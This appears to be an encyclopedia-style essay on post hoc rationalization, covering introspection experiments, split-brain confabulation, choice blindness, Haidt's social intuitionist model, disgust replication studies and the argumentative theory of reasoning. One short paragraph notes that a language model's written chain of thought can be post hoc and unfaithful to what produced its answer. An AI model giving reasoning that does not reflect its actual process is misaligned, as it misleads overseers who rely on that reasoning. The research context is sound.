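# Post hoc rationalization: whether stated reasons support conclusions reached by other means

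## When stated reasons are not what moved the speaker

Post hoc rationalization is reaching a conclusion and then presenting reasons found later as its basis. People do this with purchases, votes and moral judgments, and they mostly believe the reasons they give. For psychologists, it raises the question of how well people know the causes of their own judgments. Philosophers ask whether a reason found afterward can still support a belief, and artificial intelligence researchers have begun to ask a similar question about programs that write out their reasoning before they answer.

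In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), interviewers in a shop posed as a consumer survey team, showed 52 passersby four pairs of nylon stockings, and asked which pair was of the best quality and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. The pairs were identical, so the fabric could not explain the preference. Yet no one mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the effect came from shoppers' habit of holding out for later items, though they admitted that the cause was not obvious.

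### Reasons and causes

An explanatory reason is what caused someone to judge or act as they did. A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favor of a conclusion, whether or not it caused anyone to accept it. The position of the stockings explained the choice but did not justify it. A finer weave would have justified choosing one pair, but no pair had a finer weave. Often a single fact is both kinds of reason. For example, a driver who stops at a red light can cite the light as both the cause of her stopping and a good reason for it.

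An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the steps that led to it, as when a native speaker hears that a sentence is wrong before she can name the rule. Reasoning goes through steps that the person can follow and state, as in comparing two mortgages on paper. Post hoc reasoning is the search for reasons after a person has reached a conclusion. An employer who dislikes an applicant within the first minute and then searches her file for reasons to reject her is reasoning post hoc, and he has not yet done anything dishonest. If he then tells a colleague, and himself, that he rejected her because of a gap in her employment, he is rationalizing, because he presents a reason he found afterward as the basis of the decision.

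Confabulation is a sincere but false account of why one judged or acted, given without knowing the real cause. (Neurologists also use the word more narrowly, for false memories that follow brain damage.) It overlaps with rationalization, but a person can confabulate with nothing to defend. For example, someone drawn into the kitchen by the smell of baking may say, and believe, that she came for a glass of water. Motivated reasoning is searching for or weighing evidence in a way that favors a wanted conclusion. It can happen while the question is still open, as when a smoker who is undecided about the risk finds faults only in the alarming studies. A liar, unlike a confabulator, knows the real cause and states another, as when a manager refuses a day's leave out of spite and blames the staffing rota.

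### Influences that people fail to report

Before 1977, several cognitive psychologists had claimed that people are conscious of the results of their thinking but not of the process. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that none of them cited data on judgment or choice. They reviewed the existing experiments and ran a series of small ones, using everyday tasks and asking for explanations within seconds or minutes.

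In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Some of the pairs were meant to cue particular answers. For example, the experimenters expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues raised the frequency of the target answers from 10 to 20 percent on average. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

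If 10 percent of subjects name the target without a cue, about half of the cued subjects who named it would have done so anyway, and for them the mother's detergent may have been the true cause. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that a cue can be necessary for a response without being sufficient, and that subjects may often have been right that something else mattered more.

That defense is harder to make for their study of the halo effect (the tendency of a general impression to affect judgments of particular traits), because some subjects got the direction of influence backwards. The subjects watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and enthusiastic, and the rest saw one in which he was rigid and distrustful. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while a majority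 of those who saw the cold version found the same features irritating. The second group denied that disliking the man had affected these ratings and insisted that his looks, manner and accent had made them dislike him.

People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier showed both errors. His subjects had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When they were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they saw that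 a weight would turn a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had first watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which Maier had found didn't help, and all of them credited that cue and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain themselves by consulting a theory about what causes what, rather than a memory of the process. People cite a messy crib as the source of their pity because it is a plausible one, but they don't cite an item's place on a table as a reason for judging it better, because position seems an implausible sign of quality. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that explaining oneself this way feels like looking inward partly because people do have private knowledge of much else, such as what they were attending to and what they intended, and they confuse knowing what is in their minds with knowing how their minds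 work.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing groups. The cue doubled the number of students who said "Tide", but no one can tell which students it influenced.

### Explaining what the other half of the brain began

In studies of a few neurological patients, the experimenter knew what had caused a particular act, which was not possible in the group studies. To relieve severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, and receives the right half of the visual field. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives the left half of the visual field. After the operation, a picture shown on the patient's left reaches the right hemisphere, which usually cannot talk about it.

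*The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, describes a test that he and Joseph LeDoux had carried out almost twenty years earlier. They showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, and asked him to point to matching cards. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. They then asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. The patient could answer only from his left hemisphere, which had not seen the snow. The review *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes the start of his reply, "Oh, that's simple." He went on to say that the claw went with the chicken and that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

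Gazzaniga called the left-hemisphere mechanism he held responsible the "interpreter", and he argued that it works in everyone, looking for order even where there is none. He based part of his case on a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80 percent of the time, in random order, and the player predicts each flash. Always choosing the top would be right 80 percent of the time. People look for a pattern instead and score about 68 percent, which is what a player gets by guessing "top" on 80 percent of the trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A split-brain patient's right hemisphere comes to choose the top every time. When experimenters ask the left hemisphere why it tries to work out the sequence, it always offers a theory.

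The shovel case is hard to explain away, but it is weak evidence for a claim about everyone. Gazzaniga himself warned in Scientific American that his first three patients had turned out to be unusual, and that another had learned to speak from the right hemisphere 13 years after surgery. Patients also do not always come up with an explanation. The review *Split-Brain* describes a patient known as Joe who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" had appeared on his left, and whose remarks about the drawing showed no insight into why he had made it. More recent work has also weakened the view that surgery leaves the two hemispheres completely separate. According to *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of a single patient, evidence is accumulating that split-brain patients can detect and locate things anywhere in the visual field, and can respond in words or with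 either hand. But detecting that something appeared is very different from knowing that it was snow, so the explanation about the chicken shed still counts as a confabulation. Split-brain cases cannot show how far an intact brain works in the same way.

### Defending choices never made

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies but had not led to an experimental program. Their remedy was a method that tests whether healthy people will give reasons for a choice they did not make. The experimenter lets a person choose, secretly reverses the result, and asks for the reasons.

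*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the first experiment, in which 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to slide over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time on 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 percent. Including those who claimed afterwards to have noticed raises this to at most 26 percent. Participants noticed somewhat more often when they had more time to decide, but not when the researchers used a set of faces that looked less alike.

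The participants then explained choices they had not made. Some explanations must have been invented, because they referred to a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a smile although the woman in the substituted photograph was not smiling. Many were too general to assign to either face. Three raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of real and false choices.

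Johansson and colleagues raised the radical interpretation of that last result that confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting has to be argued for. This does not follow from the data, because true and invented reports can sound alike however common invented ones are. The answers that fitted only the original face also suggest that people kept some trace of what had drawn them to it. A simpler worry is that participants noticed the swap and were too polite to mention it, but Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out.

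Few people hold firm principles about attractiveness, so the same laboratory next tested moral views. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Half rated general principles, and the other half rated disputes then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of e-mail. When participants turned back to the first page, glue had peeled away a slip of paper, exposing new wording that reversed the meaning of two of the statements they then read aloud. Their ratings were unchanged, so someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to read e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

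Participants corrected 44 percent of the reversed principles and 50 percent of the reversed issues, usually by saying that they must have misread the question, and let the rest stand. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters all agreed on the direction. They readily gave reasons for a position they had rejected moments earlier, unlike people in moral dumbfounding, who keep a moral judgment while admitting that they have no reason for it. Participants were more likely to detect a reversal when their original rating was stronger, but they missed nearly a third of reversals even at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at detecting reversals than the others.

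The setting may have helped the trick work. Participants were looking at their own marks on paper, and the experimenter summed up each rating aloud ("so you do agree that...?") before asking for an explanation. It is usually sensible to trust one's own written record, and a participant who did so would have had to work out what someone who gave that answer must have been thinking, which is close to the inference that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Hall and colleagues saw that their result fits the view that moral judgments come from intuition and the arguments come later, but also raises a problem for it. If intuitions are gut feelings about right and wrong, the reversed statement should have felt wrong, and for many people it evidently did not.

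### How far the findings reach

The most obvious complaint is that the experimenters built these tasks to mislead. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. In their defense, they reported that most of the stimuli they expected to influence people had no effect, many they expected to have no effect did have one, and their predictions were generally no more accurate than the subjects' reports. That answers the charge of rigging fairly well, but a handful of selected tasks is still not a sample of everyday explanations, so none of the percentages above estimates how often stated reasons are false. The swapped photographs are even further from ordinary life, where, as Johansson and colleagues remarked, a person who reaches for a bottle of beer very seldom ends up holding a glass of milk.

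Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately why they respond as they do when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim will know why he dislikes the stranger. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can say something true about how they weigh evidence, because they learned how to weigh it in training. But Nisbett and Wilson denied that this accuracy comes from introspection, since an outsider who knew the same rules could have given the same explanation.

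Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job. The file varied in five respects, including whether she was attractive, had an outstanding academic record, and had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her intelligence, likability, sympathy and flexibility, then said how much each fact had affected each judgment. Other people, the "observers", never saw a file and guessed what effect such facts would have.

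| Judgment | Readers' reports against true effects | Readers' reports against observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement in pattern and 0 means none. The readers were almost exactly right about intelligence, but the observers did just as well, at .98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report does not prove self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess could be.

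The intelligence result alone is not enough to support that conclusion. A person who perceives a cause directly and a person who infers it will agree whenever both are right, so matching accuracy is compatible with real introspection. The shared mistakes are stronger evidence, because readers with a direct view of their own judgments should not have made the same mistakes as people who had never opened the file. Even so, each correlation compares group averages over just five facts, so it cannot show whether any individual knew her own peculiarities well. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the statistical tests were unsuitable. A reanalysis of this experiment found evidence that subjects did have access to their own processes.

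Choice blindness avoids the problem of averages, because each invented reason can be matched to a particular person and a known choice. It shows that ordinary people can give fluent, confident reasons without access to the cause of what they are explaining. None of the experiments shows that people usually do this. Nisbett and Wilson also granted that their studies did not rule out accurate reports, for instance from people who had been coached in what to watch for and were interrupted in the middle of a judgment.

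### Four questions about a stated reason

Calling a reason "post hoc" can express four different complaints, and some can be right when others are wrong. They concern whether the conclusion came before the reasons, whether it would change if the reasons did, what purpose giving the reasons serves, and whether the reasons support the conclusion.

Suppose that a journal editor dislikes a manuscript from its opening page and decides to reject it. She reads on for a reason to put in the letter and finds that the main table counts a third of the patients twice. She reached her conclusion before she had this reason, and the letter is meant to satisfy the author and the editorial board, as it would have been whatever she found. Her reason is still a good one, because double counting is an excellent ground for rejecting a medical paper, and it would be equally good if she had found it before forming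 any opinion. Whether the reason sustains her decision depends on what she does if the author shows that the table is correct after all. If she then accepts the paper, the reason had come to sustain a decision that it did not start. If she rejects the paper anyway and looks for another fault, her decision never depended on the reason she gave.

The experiments in this section concern the first two questions. A participant who explains his choice by praising the dark hair of a woman he did not choose cites something that cannot have caused that choice, but dark hair may be as good a reason as any for finding a face attractive.

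The same questions apply to a language model, a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage by predicting one small piece at a time. Many such models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which this text reflects the process that produced the answer. Reasoning written before the answer may still be post hoc, because the model's internal state can favor an answer before the first step is written. Experimenters can look for this by reading that state or by altering the steps.

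## The social intuitionist model of moral judgment

For decades, most psychologists who studied moral judgment followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who gave children and adults moral dilemmas and asked them to explain their answers. In the best known, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg allowed that feelings could play a part, but he held that conscious reasoning made the decision. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued instead that people mostly reach moral verdicts by intuition and reason about them afterward, largely to influence other people. He called this the social intuitionist model.

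### Judgment, intuition and reasoning

Haidt defines a moral judgment as an evaluation of someone's actions or character, as good or bad, against virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. He keeps the definition broad on purpose to include marginal cases. For example, few philosophers would call a low-fat diet a moral virtue, but in some health-conscious circles people look down on anyone who eats cheeseburgers. Praise for a daring chef falls outside the definition because nobody expects everyone to be one.

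Haidt defines a moral intuition as one that delivers a moral judgment together with a sense of good or bad. He defines moral reasoning as conscious, effortful mental activity that transforms information about people to reach a moral judgment. He counts both as forms of cognition, so he insists that the contrast between them is not one between emotion and thought.

Haidt's definition of reasoning fits awkwardly with his theory. He defines it as something people do in order to reach a judgment, which excludes looking for arguments to support a judgment already made. But he evidently means to include this, since he thinks moral reasoning usually takes this form.

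### Six links, and the case of Robert

The model consists of six processes, or "links", by which a judgment arises in one person or spreads to another. Haidt expects four of them to account for most moral judgments. In the intuitive judgment link, a person sees or hears about an event and a judgment comes to mind automatically. In the post hoc reasoning link, she searches for arguments to support it. In the reasoned persuasion link, she puts those arguments to someone else. Haidt thinks that if they change his mind, they do so by triggering a new intuition rather than by their logic. In the social persuasion link, he is swayed by knowing what his friends or allies think, without hearing any argument.

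People can change their own minds in private through the remaining two links. In the reasoned judgment link, someone follows an argument to a conclusion that overrides her intuition. Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak and she has attention to spare. If the intuition is strong, she may state the reasoned conclusion while still feeling the opposite. In the private reflection link, a person thinking about a case forms a new intuition that conflicts with her first one, for example by imagining herself in someone else's place. She then goes with the stronger intuition or uses a principle to choose between them.

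Haidt illustrates the model with a woman, here called Clara, who tells a friend, here called Ben, how Robert mistreated her. Clara already feels that Robert behaved badly, and she has found reasons to support that feeling. Suppose Ben has never met Robert. People tend to agree with those they like, and Ben has no particular need to wonder whether Robert had good reasons for what he did. Clara's verdict is enough to make Robert seem bad to him, which Haidt calls social persuasion. Her arguments may also influence him, but he might have agreed without them.

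Now suppose Robert is also Ben's friend. Ben's wish to agree with Clara conflicts with his loyalty to Robert, so he has a reason to think harder. He might picture the quarrel as Robert saw it and begin to sympathize with him (private reflection). He might even work out what Robert owed Clara and accept the answer, whatever he feels about it (reasoned judgment). But Haidt thinks people usually do this kind of thinking together. Ben might tell Clara that Robert had just lost his job. If this makes her feel sorry for Robert, Ben's argument has changed her judgment. If it doesn't, she will look for a reply, and Ben will react to that. Their friendship pushes both toward agreement. If at least one of them started without a strong feeling about Robert, their views will probably move closer. If they started with strong, opposing feelings, arguing will probably change little and may drive them further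 apart, as each thinks of more arguments for their own side.

Clara's reasons were post hoc, since they came after her judgment, but they can still help cause Ben's judgment when he hears them.

### Why Haidt doubts that reasoning causes judgment

Haidt gives four reasons for his view, but draws much of the evidence from research on other kinds of judgment. He therefore presents the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

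Haidt begins with how quickly people evaluate things. Experiments with words, faces and photographs show that people react to things as good or bad within a quarter of a second. After seeing as little as five seconds of a stranger's behavior, people form almost the same impressions as they do at leisure. He infers that moral judgments about other people arise in the same way, and that this was hard to see with Kohlberg's method. When an interviewer challenges every answer, for instance by asking whether Heinz should still steal the drug if he didn't love his wife, people reason more than they normally would.

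Haidt also argues that people reason about moral questions like lawyers defending a side chosen in advance, rather than like judges who hear the evidence before deciding. He describes two motives for this. One is the wish to get along with others. In one experiment, people expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew, and they shifted their own stated attitudes toward the partner's before the conversation began. The other is the wish to protect one's existing beliefs and values. Students with strong opinions about the death penalty uncritically accepted research that supported their view and looked much harder for flaws in research that did not. Haidt accepts that people can reason like judges if they have time, want to be accurate, and have no earlier verdict to defend and no relationship at stake. He thinks real moral disputes seldom meet these conditions.

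Haidt then extends Nisbett and Wilson's account of misreported causes to morality. He suggests that people explain their moral verdicts by drawing on their culture's norms for praise and blame. As an example, he cites research on young children, who may say that hitting is wrong "because she'll get punished". A child who judged by that rule would have to accept unpunished hitting, but young children say that hitting is wrong whether or not anyone punishes it, and some say it would be wrong even if adults ordered it. A child who cites punishment is probably repeating a reason heard from an adult.

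Haidt thinks adults have two illusions about moral reasoning. They believe that their own reasoning drives their judgments, which he compares to believing that a dog's tail wags the dog. They also expect an opponent to change his mind once they have refuted his arguments, which he compares to trying to make a dog happy by wagging its tail by hand. When the opponent doesn't change his mind, each side decides that the other is closed-minded or insincere.

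The last reason is that skill in moral reasoning is only weakly related to behaving well, and intelligence may explain much of the connection. Psychopaths can know the rules and understand the harm they do, but don't care about it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the bridge of the nose, keep their ability to reason and their knowledge of moral rules, but lose much of their emotional response and make disastrous decisions in real life.

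These arguments are not equally strong. The evidence about behavior shows that feelings affect what people do, but how people reach a verdict is a separate question. Haidt himself reports that the patients with brain damage still handle hypothetical moral dilemmas normally, so it seems that people can make at least some moral judgments without the feelings that usually accompany them. The lawyer comparison is also limited, because a person who badly wants to think a friend innocent may manage it only if she can find a passable argument, and then her biased reasoning is part of what causes her verdict. Haidt describes something similar when he writes that people with two evenly matched intuitions build a case for each, and the side with the better case begins to feel right. The evidence from children is more direct, because it shows that a child's actual judgments differ from the rule the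 child states.

### Harmless offenses and the direction of causation

Haidt had begun to doubt the rationalist view because of a study he published with Koller and Dias in 1993. They asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but harmed no one, such as eating one's dead pet dog, cleaning a toilet with the national flag, or eating a chicken carcass after using it for masturbation. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they still usually said the acts were wrong for everyone. Participants' reports of how much witnessing an act would bother them predicted their condemnation better than their claims about harm did. Haidt and Hersh later found the same pattern when they interviewed liberals and conservatives about sexual morality, and some of those participants were also morally dumbfounded.

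The finding that people condemn acts they consider harmless applies to some groups much more than to others. In *Moral Psychology*, an annotated list of his papers last updated in 2010, Haidt recalls that social classes within each country differed more in their responses than the two countries did. Defenders of his later work, writing on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, say the 1993 study already showed that educated Western cultures have a mostly harm-based morality.

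It also leaves open what caused the condemnation. Haidt had made the same complaint about a 1991 study by Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb. They found that people who condemned abortion, pornography or homosexuality tended to mention harmful consequences, while people who didn't condemn them generally mentioned none. Those who thought life begins at conception mostly opposed abortion. Turiel and his colleagues took this to show that people's factual beliefs shape their judgments. Haidt answered that the judgments could just as well shape the beliefs. Someone might feel that abortion is wrong and come to believe that life begins at conception because of that feeling.

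The same objection applies to his own result. A person may say that it would bother her to watch someone eat his dog because she already thinks that eating a pet is wrong. A strict upbringing could also produce both the discomfort and the condemnation, without either causing the other. The 1993 study is evidence against the idea that people condemn only what they believe to be harmful, but it cannot show that feeling comes before judgment. To test that, researchers have to change people's feelings and see whether their judgments change too.

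### Choosing a standard to fit the verdict

Some of the clearest experiments on post hoc reasoning vary the verdict people want to reach and then examine the standards they appeal to. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had people evaluate a man or a woman applying to be a police chief. The applicant was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Participants favored the man because they gave more weight to whichever qualification he had, not because they saw him as better qualified. The preference disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

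In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles* (2009), Uhlmann, David Pizarro and colleagues asked participants whether it is acceptable to sacrifice an innocent man to save a larger number of people. Political liberals were more willing to approve the sacrifice when the man had a stereotypically white American name than when he had a stereotypically Black American one. More conservative participants showed no such difference. In another study, the conservatives were inconsistent instead, excusing the unintended killing of civilians more readily when the dead were Iraqis than when they were Americans. When liberals answered both versions of the sacrifice question one after the other, their first answer again depended on the name, but their second answer matched the first. They seem to have regarded the principle as a general one that they had to apply consistently.

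The researchers decided which version each person read, so these results avoid the problem of correlation. They show that a preference can determine which principle a person endorses, as one would expect from Haidt's lawyer comparison. But they also show that a standard can control later judgments once someone has committed to it, as the hiring criteria did when participants chose them in advance. The results provide little evidence on whether the preference was a flash of feeling, because a person can favor one side out of habit or political loyalty.

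### Does disgust make moral judgments harsher?

The most direct way to test whether feelings cause moral judgments is to induce a feeling unrelated to the act being judged and see whether the judgment changes. Disgust suits this test because rotting food or a bad smell can cause it without anyone having done wrong. Anger is less suitable because people usually feel it when they think someone has done wrong.

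In an early experiment of this kind, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often", and then gave them six stories of wrongdoing. Participants condemned the behavior more severely when the story contained their trigger word. Haidt cited this in 2001 as evidence that a stronger gut feeling produces a stronger moral judgment. In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues reported harsher judgments from people who had smelled a foul spray, sat at a filthy desk, recalled a disgusting experience or watched a disgusting film clip. In the last three experiments, the effect appeared only in people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. In his list of papers, Haidt called this work the clearest evidence to date that disgust makes moral judgments more severe even when it is unrelated to what is being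 judged.

Other researchers had trouble repeating such results. Schnall and colleagues had also found that people judged less harshly if they washed their hands after the disgusting clip. A direct replication found no difference, although it had a 99 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the disgusted and comparison groups in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary).

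| Experiments | Estimated effect (*d*) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | .11 | .04 to .19 |
| Published | .17 | .07 to .27 |
| Unpublished | .03 | −.09 to .16 |
| Published, after correction for missing studies | −.01 | −.12 to .10 |

An effect of .11 is very small. It would put the average disgusted participant at about the 54th percentile of the comparison group, and it accounts for 0.3 percent of the variation in people's judgments. The last row corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The smaller published experiments reported suspiciously large effects, so Landy and Goodwin used a standard method that estimates which results are missing and adds them. The figure of −.01 is less secure than the others because this method has to guess what the missing studies found. But the unpublished experiments, which required no guessing,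 support the same conclusion.

Landy and Goodwin treat their estimate of .11 as an upper limit, because some methods of inducing disgust may also make people disapprove of someone before they start the task. Viewers of the film clip, in which a drug addict digs through a filthy public toilet for his drugs, may disapprove of him, and people seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. This disapproval could make their judgments harsher even if disgust had no effect.

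Schnall, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings* that the meta-analysis supported most of what they had reported, and that Landy and Goodwin had drawn the wrong conclusions from it. Landy and Goodwin (2015) stood by their conclusions in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

The meta-analysis had found larger effects from tastes and smells than from pictures, and almost none from imagined or remembered disgust. The evidence for tastes and smells came partly from a 2011 experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water and had them judge six misdeeds, including shoplifting, bribery and eating a dead pet dog. The bitter drink made judgments much harsher, with a *d* of 1.09 against water and 1.22 against punch. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*,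 Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues pooled 11 replications with 1,137 participants. People rated the bitter drink 5.84 out of 7 for disgust, against 1.36 for water. But on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 100, their ratings of the misdeeds averaged 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after punch.

In one of Ghelfi and colleagues' analyses, the difference between the bitter drink and water was statistically significant. If disgust was responsible, the bitter drink should also have produced harsher judgments than the punch, but it did not. They could rule out an overall effect as large as .30 but not one as small as .11, so their result counts against the large effect originally reported without contradicting Landy and Goodwin's estimate.

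People who are easily disgusted do tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 estimates from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of .23. As with the 1993 study, the cause could run in either direction. Landy and Goodwin point out that people who are strict about hygiene may notice more dirt and bad smells, and so feel disgust more often. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) reports that sensitivity to many kinds of feeling predicts extreme judgments of many kinds, moral or not, so the link does not seem to be specific to disgust.

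The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a passing feeling of disgust makes people much more severe, but weaker evidence against Haidt's model as a whole. A moral intuition includes a sense of good or bad but need not include disgust, and the feeling that an act itself provokes may matter even if a bad taste does not. Landy and Goodwin accept that feelings their experiments did not measure could be the main influence on moral judgment. They also mention a study in which participants had to choose between letting someone commit incest and allowing a serious harm. Beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted the verdicts better than disgust or sympathy did. That result favors the rationalists, but it too is a correlation, and Haidt could reply that people adjusted their beliefs about harm to fit the verdict.

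### How much the model leaves to reasoning

Haidt calls his model antirationalist only in the limited sense that moral reasoning is rarely the direct cause of moral judgment. He is describing how people judge, not how they should, and he cites research by Jonathan Baron showing that following moral intuitions can lead to disastrous results in public policy and public health. The model therefore doesn't show that a reason is bad because someone found it after the judgment, or that an intuition is sound because it came first.

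In Haidt's model, people can also influence each other through reasoning. Four of his six links involve reasoning, and in three of those it can change a judgment, either someone else's or the reasoner's own. He thinks Martin Luther King Jr.'s "I Have a Dream" speech worked because its metaphors and images made white Americans feel that segregation was unjust. He advises people who want to judge better to talk with wise, open-minded people, because these conversations are likely to trigger intuitions they would not have had alone. He even praises the schools that Kohlberg set up in the 1970s, where students made their own rules and had the same vote as their teachers, because constant practice and discussion could gradually shape students' intuitions about fairness.

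These concessions make the model more believable but harder to test. A person who reasons her way to a new moral view does not refute the model, since Haidt says this sometimes happens, particularly among philosophers. He disagrees with the rationalists largely about how often it happens, and he offers no count. He does propose some tests. If reasoning comes after judgment, then distracting people while they judge should make their justifications worse but leave their verdicts unchanged. People who are reasoning post hoc should also try to alter the facts of a story, keep the same verdict when the facts change a great deal, and take longer to produce their first real reason after giving a verdict. Keeping the same verdict when the facts change is the strongest evidence of these, because a delay shows only that the reason came later, not that the person would have reached the same verdict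 without it.

Haidt's later summaries keep the main claim but state it more carefully. In a 2007 article in *Science*, he listed four principles of moral psychology. One was "Intuitive primacy (but not dictatorship)". Another was that moral thinking is for "social doing", meaning that people reason mainly to prepare for dealing with others rather than to find the truth. He also developed the model into moral foundations theory, which holds that cultures build their different moralities on five innate psychological systems, concerned with harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. By 2010, Haidt was describing moral judgments as quick and intuitive, like judgments of beauty, and still held that reasoning affects them mainly when people talk, gossip and argue.

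## The argumentative theory of reasoning

Haidt thought that people reason about morality mainly to influence each other. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber made a similar claim about reasoning on any subject. They argued that it evolved mainly so that people could persuade others with arguments and judge the arguments they heard. Psychologists had spent decades finding faults in human reasoning, such as failures at simple logic and a habit of looking only for support for existing beliefs, but most still assumed that its purpose was to help individuals reach better beliefs and decisions. Mercier and Sperber proposed that many of these supposed faults are to be expected in an ability suited to arguing.

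### Inference and argument

Mercier and Sperber define an inference as a process that produces a new belief, expectation or plan from information the mind already has. Most inferences are unconscious. For example, a woman who hears a key turn in the lock expects her husband to walk in, without thinking through any reasons. An argument is a set of statements in which some (the premises) appear as reasons to accept another (the conclusion). If a guest asked her how she knew who was at the door, she could answer that nobody else has a key. That is a good argument, but its steps need not match what happened in her mind when she heard the lock.

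Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" in a narrow sense, to mean finding reasons or judging how well they support a conclusion. They claim that this also depends on intuition, and give Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" as an example. Most people see at once that the premise supports the conclusion, because it would be inconsistent to assert "I think" and deny "I am". But it is hard to say what makes the argument good, and philosophers still disagree about it. People are aware of the premise and the conclusion, but not of how they recognized that one supports the other. In a longer argument, they rely on a judgment of this kind at every step.

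Mercier and Sperber conclude that people have a specialized mental mechanism for intuitions about reasons, just as they have one for working out what someone else is thinking. The mechanism deals only with reasons, but people can have reasons for anything, so they can use it on any subject. On this account, post hoc reasoning is ordinary. One process produces a belief, and a different one produces a reason for it when somebody asks.

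### Why listeners need arguments

Mercier and Sperber use "function" to mean an effect of a trait that explains why the trait evolved and lasted. A trait can have several functions, and its structure may show which is the main one. People can walk and run, but human feet suit walking better, which is evidence that walking is the main function of feet. Similarly, reasoning may sometimes correct a solitary thinker's mistakes even if it did not evolve mainly for that purpose.

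Their explanation starts with the problem that speakers can often gain by deceiving listeners, while communication lasts only if both gain from it. Some animal signals are hard to fake, as when a deer grows antlers that a weaker deer could not grow, but people can say almost anything, true or not. Listeners therefore need ways to guard against misinformation, called epistemic vigilance. They consider how competent and well-meaning the speaker is and whether the message fits what they already believe. Children can judge a speaker's competence in a basic way by age three, and they learn to distrust people who mean harm between three and six.

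A listener who rejects everything that conflicts with her beliefs will be safe from lies but will also miss useful truths. Mercier's review of the evidence, *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin just tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. She has to take Martin's word for the premise, which she will do for a plain fact like that, but she can see for herself that the conclusion follows.

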